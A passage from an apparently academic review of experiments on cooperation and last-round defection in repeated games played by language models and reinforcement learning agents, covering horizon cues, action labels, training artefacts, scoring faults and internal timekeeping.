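A clean test changes only the information agents have about when the game ends. The experiments below come close, but most report only averages over all rounds, so they show how the horizon affects cooperation in general and are weaker evidence about the last round.

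### A stated length against stated odds

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* repeated an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run on people, this time using GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt cast the model as a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, playing for money. In some games, it stated a length of one, two or four rounds. In others, a dice roll after each round decided whether the game went on. The probability of continuing was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so these games also lasted one, two or four rounds on average.

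Players scored 65 points each when both cooperated and 35 each when both defected. When only one defected, the defector scored 100 and the partner 10. The table shows the percentage cooperation rates, averaged over all rounds.

| Expected rounds | People, stated length | People, stated odds | Models, stated length | Models, stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
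| 4 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 37.8 |

The wording of the games, rather than their horizon, may explain why the models cooperated more under stated odds. A game that lasts one round and a game with no chance of a second round are the same game, and people treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often in the version with dice, a gap of 17 percentage points. The horizon cannot explain that gap, so something else in the wording must have produced it. The gaps in the two longer games were no larger, at 17 and 14 points. The researchers suggest that phrases about the future encourage the models to cooperate even when there will be no more rounds.

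Almost all of this effect came from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5 per cent of games when told the game would last one round, but in every game when told the chance of another round was zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 25 and 62.5 per cent. The other four models averaged about 9 per cent in both versions. In the four-round games, those four cooperated slightly less when given the odds of another round than when given the game's length (14 against 18 per cent).

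With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 0.54. Raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses the threshold, so it should matter a great deal to an agent that works out its incentives. People's cooperation rose by 10 percentage points, while the models' average stayed at 38 per cent. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o1 and R1, cooperated no more than 9 per cent of the time under any horizon, so a shorter horizon could hardly make them defect more.

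The averages also do not show whether cooperation fell at the end of a game. GPT-4o cooperated 46.9 per cent of the time in games with a known length of four rounds. That average could have come from cooperating at the same rate in every round, or from cooperating 62.5 per cent of the time in the first three rounds and never in the fourth.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* includes a longer contrast, between games known to last 50 rounds and games with a 5 per cent risk of ending after each round, but it neither reports results separately for the two horizons nor names the models. The comparison would have been feasible. Language models played 20 games against each of 240 classical strategies, and about 8 per cent of games with a 5 per cent risk reach round 50, which is nearly 400 games out of 4,800. Cooperation in that round could have served as a control for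 round 50 of the fixed-length games, since the players would have had equally long histories.

### Three risks of ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros set the probability that a match would end after any round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent and kept the wording of the prompt the same. Each prompt included this probability, the rules, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the moves so far. It told the model to maximise its total score and asked for a short explanation followed by a move.

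Each tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. They all played each other in five phases, and the more successful players gained copies from one phase to the next. The table shows the models' cooperation rates in per cent. Only the two newer models played at a 75 per cent risk.

| Model | 10% risk of ending | 25% risk | 75% risk |
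|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1 | 47.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9 | 80.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6 | 87.1 | 95.7 |

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns most when the risk of the game ending is 10 or 25 per cent, and defection earns most when it is 75 per cent. An agent that worked this out would cooperate about as much at 25 per cent as at 10, and much less at 75. Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly followed this pattern. GPT-4o mini received the same information and cooperated even more.

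Differences between the opponents probably do not explain Gemini's collapse. By the fourth phase of the tournament with a 75 per cent risk, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, and the other seven followed a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. But at that risk, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a model makes before it has seen anything of its opponent. Even if all of Gemini's few cooperative moves had been opening moves, it would have opened with cooperation only about 3 per cent of the time.

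At a 10 per cent risk, Gemini must usually have opened with cooperation. It seldom cooperated again once either side had defected, so it could not otherwise have reached 85 per cent cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but Gemini made more than a thousand moves in the harshest tournament, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This is the clearest case here of a stated horizon changing a model's play while its parameters stayed the same. However, Gemini defected from the start, so this was not endgame defection. GPT-4o mini's reaction confirms that the effect of the cue depends on how training taught each model to respond to it.

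### What the shape of the decline implies

In a ten-round game, an agent may cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten. Defecting only in the last round is the best reply to tit-for-tat and takes very little reasoning. The agent could also have memorised the rule that players defect in the last round. In either case, it should wait until round twelve to defect if the prompt announces twelve rounds. If it still starts defecting in round ten, it is responding to something else, such as the length of the history.

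A gradual decline in cooperation under a known horizon is harder to derive from the payoffs. An agent that expects its partner to defect early has reason to defect earlier too, but it should still switch all at once. A smooth curve therefore suggests a looser rule, such as cooperating less often as the end approaches. The curve may also be an effect of averaging, as with the sellers' price curves, so researchers need to look at individual games first.

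If players are told that a game has the same chance of ending after every round, a gradual decline in cooperation cannot be a correct response to those odds. The students in Duffy and colleagues' experiment showed such a decline.

The third possibility is a uniform shift, in which a different horizon changes cooperation by a similar amount in every round, including the first. If the game has a constant chance of ending after each round, the expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so an agent that calculates correctly should behave the same way throughout. Gemini's defection when that chance was 75 per cent fits this pattern. If the horizon is known, however, a uniform shift suggests that the model responds to the kind of game it is playing but not to how close the end is.

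### Calculated or recalled

Teo found a shift of that kind in the public goods game. Teo told the models either that they would play ten rounds or that each round had a 0.8 probability of leading to another. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model put between 1.8 and 3.3 more of its 20 tokens into the shared pot under the open-ended version, depending on the randomness setting. Smaller models, and base models of every size, contributed about the same under both versions.

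The open-ended game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one. A model that compared only how much future interaction it could expect would have no reason to contribute more in the open-ended game. Game theory provides a reason, because full contribution can be an equilibrium at a continuation probability of 0.8 but not in a game with a known end. Teo argues that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and applied this to the whole category, rather than working out the game theory.

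Part of the evidence for this is that the same model barely reacted to an explicit announcement of the final round. But the published prompt for that test describes a task of ten rounds, lists results for only the first two, and then announces that this is the final round. A model that kept count might reasonably disregard the announcement because it contradicts the rest of the prompt. Including nine rounds of history would have made the test much more convincing. The prompt also allowed only a number as the answer, so the model could not work through the consequences in writing.

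In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game, a standard model of competition in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers everyone's profit per unit. In their example, a firm that produces x units earns x(15 − X), where X is the two firms' total output. If each firm maximises its own profit, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If both cut output to 3.75 units, each earns about 28, so cooperating here means producing less.

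The agents started at 5 units and had cut output to 3.75 by round five. In round nine, one agent raised its output to 4.5. Yao and colleagues report that in the final round an agent produced 5.25 units, exactly the quantity that maximised its own profit against a rival producing 4.5.

Gemini must have calculated that it should produce 5.25 units, which is the right output only against a rival that produces 4.5. A model could hardly remember that figure from a textbook, though it might remember that the equilibrium of this game is 5 units each. Gemini may still have recalled the general rule that the last round is the time to defect. The small increase in round nine also suggests that the approaching end affected play before the final round.

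Yao and colleagues do not say how many games this result is based on, so it may describe a single run. Their instructions also encouraged calculation by asking the agents to work out their potential profit before choosing. When another version left out the number of rounds, the agents became unstable, as if switching at random between short-term and long-term play. This suggests that the stated length influenced the agents, but the paper reports no figures for this version and notes that behaviour varied greatly between models.

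Teo's Qwen model and Gemini Pro differ in size, training, the game they played and whether they could reason in writing, so comparing them does not show which of these differences allows a model to calculate how to play an endgame. Asking Gemini for only a number, and giving Qwen space to reason, would at least separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model.

### The words on the actions

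The horizon is one of many features of a prompt that might trigger defection or cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested several others. Four open models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and replied only with the name of an action. The original prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was its equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then removed or changed these features in stages. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated, in per cent.

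| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, actions called Cooperate and Defect | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, without the stated equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral task, same action names | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, same action names, rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Neutral task, actions called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

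The three larger models almost always cooperated when one of the actions was called Cooperate. Replacing the two action names cut their cooperation by roughly half or more, although the incentives were the same. In six other social dilemmas with randomly generated payoffs and neutral labels, these models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time.

The effect of the labels was uneven, however. Each condition had only three to five sampled runs per model, and the results under neutral labels varied widely. When the models always gave their most probable answer instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, even with the labels Circle and Square.

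Llama-3-8B's choices depended on wording in a different way. It almost always defected when the prompt named the game, cooperated about half the time when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, and always cooperated after the researchers doubled each payoff and added one, which leaves the best choice unchanged. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that this model defects because it recognises the prisoner's dilemma, without computing anything from the payoffs. A model could recall the standard solution to the finitely repeated game in the same way after reading a stated number of rounds.

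The researchers also examined Llama-3-8B with a logit lens, which converts the state of each layer into a provisional answer. With the usual action names, the provisional answer leaned towards defection through the first three quarters of the network, rose to 95 per cent cooperation near the end and fell to 39 per cent in the final layer. When the actions were named Circle and Square, the late swing disappeared. The researchers could also move the probability of cooperation from zero to 92.5 per cent, without changing the prompt, by fixing one component of the network's internal state at different values.

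What that component represents is less certain. When the researchers derived it again from fresh prompts, they got a nearly unrelated component with little effect on the choice. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final logit lens reading, 82 per cent, but defected in practically every round when it reasoned step by step. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the final reading ranks three of the models by how much they cooperate in that mode.

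Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not vary the horizon, so their experiment does not show whether an announced last round would have broken the larger models' cooperation. In experiments that do vary it, the names of the actions could hide its effect. If the word "Cooperate" is enough to make a model cooperate 100 per cent of the time, the same model might still respond strongly to an announced end when the actions have neutral names. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* called the actions U and D or L and R, Payne and Alloui-Cros called them C and D, and Affonso used letters chosen at random. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from these labels, and testing each horizon with both neutral names and words like "Cooperate" would show how much.

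### What the written reasons are worth

Prompted models can explain their moves. If a model writes that it is defecting because the game is about to end, that suggests the horizon is the cause. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and had two language models classify a random tenth of them. The table shows the share that mentioned the horizon, among the explanations on which the two classifiers agreed.

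| Risk of ending | Gemini models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.6% (696 of 1,077) | 58.3% (380 of 652) |
| 25% | 55.0% (120 of 218) | 42.6% (55 of 129) |
| 75% | 98.6% (146 of 148) | 30.0% (3 of 10) |

Gemini defected when the risk of the game ending was highest, and its explanations in that condition almost always mentioned the horizon. The overall totals are less reliable. The paper reports that the horizon appears in 94 per cent of Gemini's explanations and 76 per cent of those from OpenAI's models, but its counts for the separate conditions, including a further tournament with a 10 per cent risk, give totals of only 70 and 58 per cent.

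Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the explanations are part of how the models decide. The model writes its explanation before its move, in one continuous text, so the explanation can influence the move. They also point to systematic links between the two. At a 25 per cent risk, for example, Gemini cooperated 63 per cent of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 82 per cent when it didn't.

Such a correlation could also arise because the stated risk leads the model to defect and, separately, to write about the risk. The comparison cannot be made at a 75 per cent risk, where it would matter most, because only two of Gemini's 148 explanations left the horizon out. Mentioning the horizon is also not always associated with defection, since OpenAI's models cooperated more often when they mentioned it (91 per cent) than when they did not (84 per cent). In one case, a model noted the 75 per cent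 chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway, explaining that this could build trust if the game continued.

The best evidence for Payne and Alloui-Cros's view is a match in which Gemini miscalculated the game's expected length. With a 75 per cent risk of ending, the game should have lasted 1.33 rounds on average, but Gemini wrote that it should last four and cooperated to secure the benefits of a longer relationship. The error would explain this unusual move. But Gemini could already have been likely to cooperate and produced the faulty sum to match, and a single case is not enough to establish which came first.

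Asking models for reasons changes how they play. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when it had to name an action immediately, and defected in almost every round when it first reasoned step by step. Both Qwen models also moved from full cooperation to mostly defecting. The written text therefore influenced the choice, at least in these models. It is still unclear which part of the text did so, and whether a sentence about the horizon had more effect than the rest.

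Agents' explanations can also mislead researchers who build theories on them. Yao and colleagues concluded from their agents' reasoning that concern for the rival's profit fades steadily as the rounds run out, and they built a formula on this. For a ten-round game, the formula caps the weight on the rival's profit at 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, where 1 means that an agent values the rival's profit as much as its own. The weights they inferred from actual output were 1.0 in round five, 0.6 in round nine and zero in the last round. Cooperation lasted longer and ended more abruptly than the agents' accounts implied.

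Researchers could test whether a model's explanation affects its choice by editing the explanation. They could change the four rounds in Gemini's explanation to 1.33, let the model continue writing from that point and record whether it now defects. They could also delete every sentence about the horizon, but leave the stated risk in the prompt, to test whether the model responds to the risk even without writing about it.

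## The case that late defection is an artefact of how games are built and scored

Training by reward needs episodes, so the software has to restart the game from time to time. The easiest way is to stop every game after the same number of rounds. But researchers often use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to model a relationship with no set end, such as that between neighbouring countries. A fixed length adds a last round that they never meant to study, in which players can defect without being punished.

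If the artefact explanation is right, late defection comes from either this mismatch or software that records moves the agent never chose. Anyone with the code can test either possibility by correcting the fault and rerunning the experiment.

### Real endings and interruptions

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes termination, where the task ends and no further reward can come, from truncation, where the experimenter interrupts a task that would otherwise have continued.

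Tasks that really end and tasks that are only interrupted call for different training. In a task that really ends, the same situation is worth less with one step left than with a hundred, so the remaining time is part of the state and the agent should see it. In a task that is only interrupted, the agent should keep counting future rewards, so its learning target at the interruption should be r + γ times the estimated value of the situation it has reached, instead of the reward r alone. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They say it is a common mistake to treat interruptions as real ends, and the standard software they worked with did so by default.

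One of their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot's input included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. The dive gained some distance, and the episode ended before the resulting fall could reduce its reward. With bootstrapping at the time limit, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

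Pardo and colleagues also constructed a minimal example in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for 1 point into a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent can learn this if it sees the time; otherwise it can do no better than stay put. The task has no partner, so a sudden switch at the last step need not involve any attitude towards one.

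### Round ten against tit-for-tat

The same choice of target can change which move is better in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has cooperated with tit-for-tat for nine rounds. If the program treats round ten as the real end of the game, the target is 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so the agent learns to defect.

Now suppose the program treats round ten as an interruption. If the agent cooperates, tit-for-tat will cooperate next, and continued cooperation from there is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30 points. The target for cooperating is therefore 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. If the agent defects, tit-for-tat will defect next. The agent's best response is then to cooperate once for 0 points and return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. The target for defecting is therefore 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, which is 0.7 less than the target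 for cooperating.

That margin is small. Cooperation has the higher target only if the agent values facing a partner about to cooperate at least 2.2 points more than facing one about to retaliate, and the true difference is 3. Early in training, when all the agent's estimates may still be zero, the targets are again 5 for defection and 3 for cooperation. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reliable predictions.

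The calculation also assumes that the agent can't see the round number. If it can, the situation after round ten is the start of round eleven, which it never plays. Its table entries for round eleven keep their starting values. If these are all equal, they add the same amount to both targets, and defecting still wins by 2 points. (A neural network would fill the gap by extrapolating from earlier rounds, with results that are hard to predict.)

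In the fourth combination, the round number is hidden from the agent and round ten is treated as a real end. The agent cannot tell round ten from round four, so it averages over both. If it cooperates almost all the time, about one in ten of its updates for this situation includes no future reward. The estimated value is then about 15.8 points for cooperating and about 15.2 for defecting. Wrongly treating round ten as the end makes the future look less valuable in every round, much as a random ending would, but does not single out the last one.

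| | Program treats round ten as a real end | Program treats round ten as an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the round number | Cooperate 3, defect **5** | Defecting still better by 2 |
| Agent does not see it | Cooperate **15.8**, defect 15.2 | Cooperate **30**, defect 29.3 |

In this example, late defection depends on both a visible round number and a fixed game length. Bootstrapping alone does not remove it, and some training methods cannot bootstrap at all. GRPO, which Piche and colleagues used, does not estimate what a situation is worth, so there is no estimate to add when the game stops. A designer using such a method has to vary the length of the games instead.

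### When the last round is real

For games that actually end, Pardo and colleagues recommend coding the time limit as a real end and showing the agent the remaining time, which is the treatment that produces late defection. In Friedrich and colleagues' study of airline sellers, for example, seats are worthless after departure, so a seller that undercuts its rival at the last step is responding correctly to the market. Affonso told the models in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds, and it did, so a model that defects in the tenth is also playing the game as described.

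Whether late defection is an artefact therefore depends on what the designer wanted to study. A program that correctly models airline ticket sales can be the wrong model for a trading relationship. An agent can also learn to defect even when the defection is an artefact. Hopper, for example, learned to dive, although it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

A fixed length is also not enough to produce late defection. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other in ten-round games. The models' instructions included the number of rounds, the goal of maximising their total points, and a persona, which was a short description of a strategic player who looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent. When the persona was written in plain prose, the models cooperated in 98.2 per cent of their moves.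 Even if every defection had come in round ten, they would still have cooperated 82 per cent of the time in that round.

When Ye and colleagues rewrote the persona as a bulleted list, cooperation dropped to 23.0 per cent. The payoffs and the number of rounds stayed the same, so the existence of a last round did not cause the drop. But the experimenters had not trained GPT-5.2 on these games, so it could not have learned anything from their fixed length. The result is therefore little evidence about game-trained agents, for which the artefact explanation is strongest.

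### Random lengths as a remedy

In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every game lasted 200 moves, and the entrants knew this when they wrote their programs. For the second, in 1980, he gave each move a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, so that no program could aim a defection at the final move. This gives a median length of 200 moves. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments. A last-round defection has little effect on the result of a game this long, since it adds 2 points to about 600, whereas in a ten-round game it adds 2 points to 30.

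A random length works as a remedy only if it has no known maximum. The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper described games whose length was drawn evenly from 7 to 15 rounds, with the upper limit known to the players. Under that rule, the chance of another round would fall from 8 in 9 after round 7 to 1 in 2 after round 14 and zero after round 15, so players could still reason backwards from round 15.

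*AI4GCC* recommends random game lengths for a competition in which learning agents represent countries negotiating over the climate. It suggests that they might help cooperation or at least prevent "any weird behavior in the last period". The paper doesn't test this, but it includes a small experiment on a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, in which the agent observed only the previous pair of moves. The agent learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat regardless of the previous moves, but soon learned to always defect against a copy of itself.

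Baker found the same result in games of random length. His payoffs were 4 for temptation, 2 for reward, 0 for punishment and −2 for the sucker's payoff, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. In his games the chance was 0.9, but agents trained only on their own points still ended in permanent defection.

The agents cooperated when Baker also changed the rewards during training. In each game, they received a random share of each other's points, and each had different, imprecise information about the size of the shares. They still cooperated with each other in the test games, where each agent again kept its own points. They also defected more against a permanent defector than against a permanent cooperator. When all the agents received the same imprecise information, they went back to defecting throughout.

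Random lengths therefore remove the reason to defect in a particular round, but they don't make selfish learners cooperate. This complicates testing the artefact explanation by switching to random lengths. If endgame defection disappears, the agents may have learned to cooperate to the end, or they may have stopped cooperating altogether. The cooperation rate in the first few rounds would distinguish these two cases.

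The earlier problem of the unplayed eleventh round doesn't apply to Baker's agents, even though they could see the step number. About 35 per cent of their training games continued beyond round ten, so the agents had plenty of experience of later rounds.

Baker's published totals don't separate out the last round of these two-player games, but another of his experiments examines a final step. Random pairs from a group of three agents took turns to play while the third agent watched. In the test, Baker kept one trained agent out of the game until the final step, when it played a fixed-strategy partner it had previously only watched. The trained agents defected much more often against a permanent defector than against a permanent cooperator. An agent that always defected at the end would have treated both alike. However, these agents could not know that the step was the last, and they had no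 long partnership of their own to end.

### What the agent can see

The set-ups in recent work differ in whether an agent can single out the last round at all.

| Study | Length of training games | Can the agent identify the last round? |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Random, ten rounds on average | No, although it sees the step number |
| *AI4GCC*, small experiment | No fixed end | There is no last round |
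| *Best Response Shaping* | Six rounds | No, it sees only the previous pair of moves |
| Piche and colleagues | Ten rounds | Perhaps, by counting the rounds in its context |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Twenty steps | Yes, from the time step |

Endgame defection is realistically possible only in the last two rows. Steady cooperation to the end by the agent in *Best Response Shaping* would therefore not show whether it would exploit a last round it could recognise. Hiding the time can also create an artefact, in which the agent keeps cooperating because it cannot tell when to defect.

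Even a visible fixed end did not always produce late defection. In Friedrich and colleagues' market, only the DQN sellers defected at the end. A fixed length makes late defection possible, but whether an agent defects also depends on the rest of the training.

### A benchmark for a different game

A researcher can also misjudge cooperation by comparing it with the wrong theory. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, the first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper, described a known upper limit of fifteen rounds and so took permanent defection as the rational prediction. Models that kept cooperating seemed to depart from that prediction, and the paper treated this as a sign that they were keeping track of the relationship with their partner.

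The researchers later checked the records and found that the program had never drawn game lengths at random or told the models of any upper limit, so backward induction had no round to start from. The corrected version withdraws the benchmark and reports cooperation without comparing it to one.

The same moves can thus look irrational or reasonable depending on what the players knew. A drop in cooperation in round fifteen would have been equally easy to misread. It would have looked like a correct response to the known end of the game as first described, but in the game actually played, the models had no information that round fifteen was the last.

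### Defections that nobody chose

The other fault in that study was the cap on answer length, which also applied to a model's hidden reasoning. The cap left many of Kimi K2's answers empty, and the program recorded them as defections. The table shows when in the game these empty answers occurred. Its third column is the number of recorded moves minus the number of actual answers.

| Rounds | Recorded moves | Empty answers | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in actual answers |
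|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,600 | 82 (5%) | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 1,600 | 159 (10%) | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 1,600 | 202 (13%) | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 1,600 | 232 (15%) | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| 9–10 | 1,600 | 239 (15%) | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 4,000 | 603 (15%) | 76.0% | 89.5% |

The share of empty answers tripled over the course of the game. If it had stayed constant, cooperation would have looked too low by a similar amount in every round. All but 19 of the empty answers came from Kimi K2, which made 256 of the moves in each pair of rounds. Between a quarter and a third of its answers were empty in rounds one and two, and at least 86 per cent in rounds nine and ten. A likely reason is that the model had more history to reason about as the game went on.

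In the records, Kimi K2 therefore often appeared to cooperate at first and then defect. The first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing", a claim the researchers have since retracted. The false defections also raised its score, because its opponents mostly cooperated. No other model won a game against it.

Leaving out the empty answers removes most of the decline, but cooperation in the actual answers still fell by about 5 percentage points between the first two rounds and the last five. Some of this may be a real change in how the models played. But Kimi K2's opponents saw its false defections in their game history and could retaliate, and those retaliations count as actual answers. Separating the games that involved Kimi K2 from the rest would show how much of the remaining decline these retaliations explain. Cooperation did not fall further after round ten,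 though the average for the last five rounds could hide a change in round fifteen alone.

When a model gave an unusable answer, the program's default move determined how the model appeared to play. In an auction that Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran as a comparison, the program replaced each unusable answer with the equilibrium bid, which is half the item's value to the bidder. Nearly 89 per cent of Kimi K2's answers in the auction were unusable, so it appeared to be an ideally rational bidder there, although it had appeared to be a ruthless defector in the other game.

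Ye and colleagues use a similar default. If the program can't read a valid move in a model's answer, it prompts the model once more, and if that fails too it records a defection. This default can only lower the cooperation rate, so it can't explain the high cooperation of GPT-5.2 with the plain persona, where at most 1.8 per cent of the moves could have been unreadable answers. With the bulleted persona, 77 per cent of the recorded moves were defections, and we can't tell from the cooperation rate alone how many of them the model chose.

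Defection is a particularly bad default for failed answers in endgame research, because prompts grow longer with every round and failures may become more common towards the end. Recording a failed answer as missing solves the problem only for the player that failed. The partner still needs a move to respond to, and any move the program invents can alter the rest of the game. It would be safer to allow longer answers, ask again when one fails, and discard the whole game if the model still gives no move.

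## Whether an agent can find the end without being told

Deleting the round counter is not enough to tell a disposition from a response to a cue, because the agent may still be able to identify the round in another way. Suppose an agent trained on ten-round games still cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth after the experimenter has deleted the counter. The counter can't have triggered that defection, but another cue, such as the length of the recorded history, may have.

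The opposite result is also ambiguous. An agent that stops defecting once the round counter is hidden may be just as ready to exploit a last round but unable to recognise one. Hiding the counter is therefore a fair test only if the experimenter also removes every other cue to the round number, or makes knowing the round useless.

### When counting rounds helps

If all training games lasted ten rounds, an agent that can count to ten knows exactly when the end comes. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, counting is worthless, because a game that has reached round ten is no more likely to stop there than it was in round one. (The students who tried to time their defections in Duffy and colleagues' experiment faced constant odds of this kind.)

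Many designs fall between these extremes. In general, the chance that a game which has reached round t ends there is

P(length = t) / P(length ≥ t).

Suppose training games last 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 rounds, each equally often. Round eight then has a 1/5 chance of being the last. If the game continues, four possible lengths remain, so the chance is 1/4 in round nine, and it keeps rising until it reaches 1 in round twelve. The table also gives the value of each move against a partner who plays grim trigger and has seen only cooperation so far, assuming payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the best play afterwards.

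| Round | Chance that it is the last | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/5 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In round ten, for example, defecting earns 5 points immediately and an average of 1 more from any later rounds. Cooperating earns 3 points and gives a two-thirds chance of reaching round eleven, which is worth 5.5 points. If the chance of ending were always one in ten, cooperating would be worth 30 points and defecting 14 in every round.

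An agent trained on these games has a clear reason to defect only in round twelve, and only a fifth of the games get that far. It could learn to defect in that round every time and still cooperate throughout a ten-round test. Testing whether such an agent has learned to defect at the end therefore requires games as long as the longest one it trained on.

Only a geometric distribution of game lengths, which *AI4GCC* suggests as one option, keeps the chance of ending the same in every round. Adding a distant upper limit does little harm, however. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of language models in social dilemmas, gave each round a 99 per cent chance of leading to another and stopped any game at 500 rounds, a length that fewer than one game in a hundred would reach.

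### Networks that keep their own count

A recurrent network passes an internal state from one step to the next, so it can count steps even if nothing in its input changes. Researchers have studied this ability with interval timing tasks, in which an agent has to measure or produce a stretch of time.

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) had agents watch a simulated screen on which two flashes marked the start and end of an interval lasting 10 to 100 video frames. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target. An agent with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, became almost perfectly accurate and also reproduced intervals it had not seen in training. The network had in effect learned to count up and then down, since the combined activity of its memory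 units rose during the interval and fell after the second flash, returning to its starting level when the time was up.

The agent learned just as well when Deverett and colleagues left the LSTM at its random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. Other work also suggests that recurrent networks easily develop internal clocks. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, report that "time cells", which are active at particular moments, and "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls, emerge in these networks without being designed in. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025), 21 per cent of the units in a trained agent were time cells and 62 per cent were ramping cells, although training had barely changed the network's internal dynamics. A designer who gives an agent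 this kind of memory may unintentionally give it a clock as well.

An agent can also keep time without the input that helped it learn to do so. In Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, an LSTM agent watched 20 frames of video and had to mark every fourth one. It gained a point for each correct mark and lost one for each wrong or missed mark. After training, much of the activity in its memory rose and fell in a four-frame cycle. The agent still scored the maximum 5 points when the screen stayed blank, and 4.35 when the frames came in random order. But agents trained from the start on blank, unchanging or random video never learned the task.

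Hiding a cue during the test therefore measures something different from hiding it during training. If an agent trained with a round counter still defects in round ten after the counter is removed, it may have learned to keep its own count as well. If it stops defecting then, it may have relied on the counter because that was easier, and could have learned to count if the counter had never been there. Training a second agent without the counter would show whether an agent can learn to count on its own.

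The most varied evidence comes from Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, a set of timing tasks in a simulated kitchen. In the simplest task, an agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup to cook and delivers it. Cooking takes between 4 and 24 steps, depending on the version, and nothing shows how much time has passed. Checking the oven carries no penalty, and agents with no memory checked it from the start. Agents with larger recurrent networks tended to wait for roughly the cooking time before checking. Their movements while waiting varied, which suggests that they kept time internally rather than by repeating a fixed routine.

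In another task, the oven signalled when the soup was ready, and the agent had to deliver it to one of two counters depending on whether cooking had taken a short or a long time. Among training runs in which agents learned to deliver soup, only 8.3 per cent of those without memory passed this timing test, compared with between 75 and 100 per cent of those with the larger recurrent networks. Performance fell to 79 per cent when agents had to time two ovens with different starting points, and to about 25 per cent with three, but an agent in a repeated game needs to keep only one count.

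A recurrent agent can learn a fixed duration from rewards, and ten rounds is well within the range of these experiments. But none of them tests defection, because the agents had no partner to cooperate with. Most of these tasks also gave a stronger incentive to keep time, since an agent that couldn't do so lost much of its reward. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, recognising the last round adds only 2 points to a score of 30. The oven task suggests that a large reward may not be necessary, since those agents learned to wait even though early checks carried no penalty. Defecting too early, however, provokes retaliation, so an agent with an unreliable count may do better to keep cooperating.

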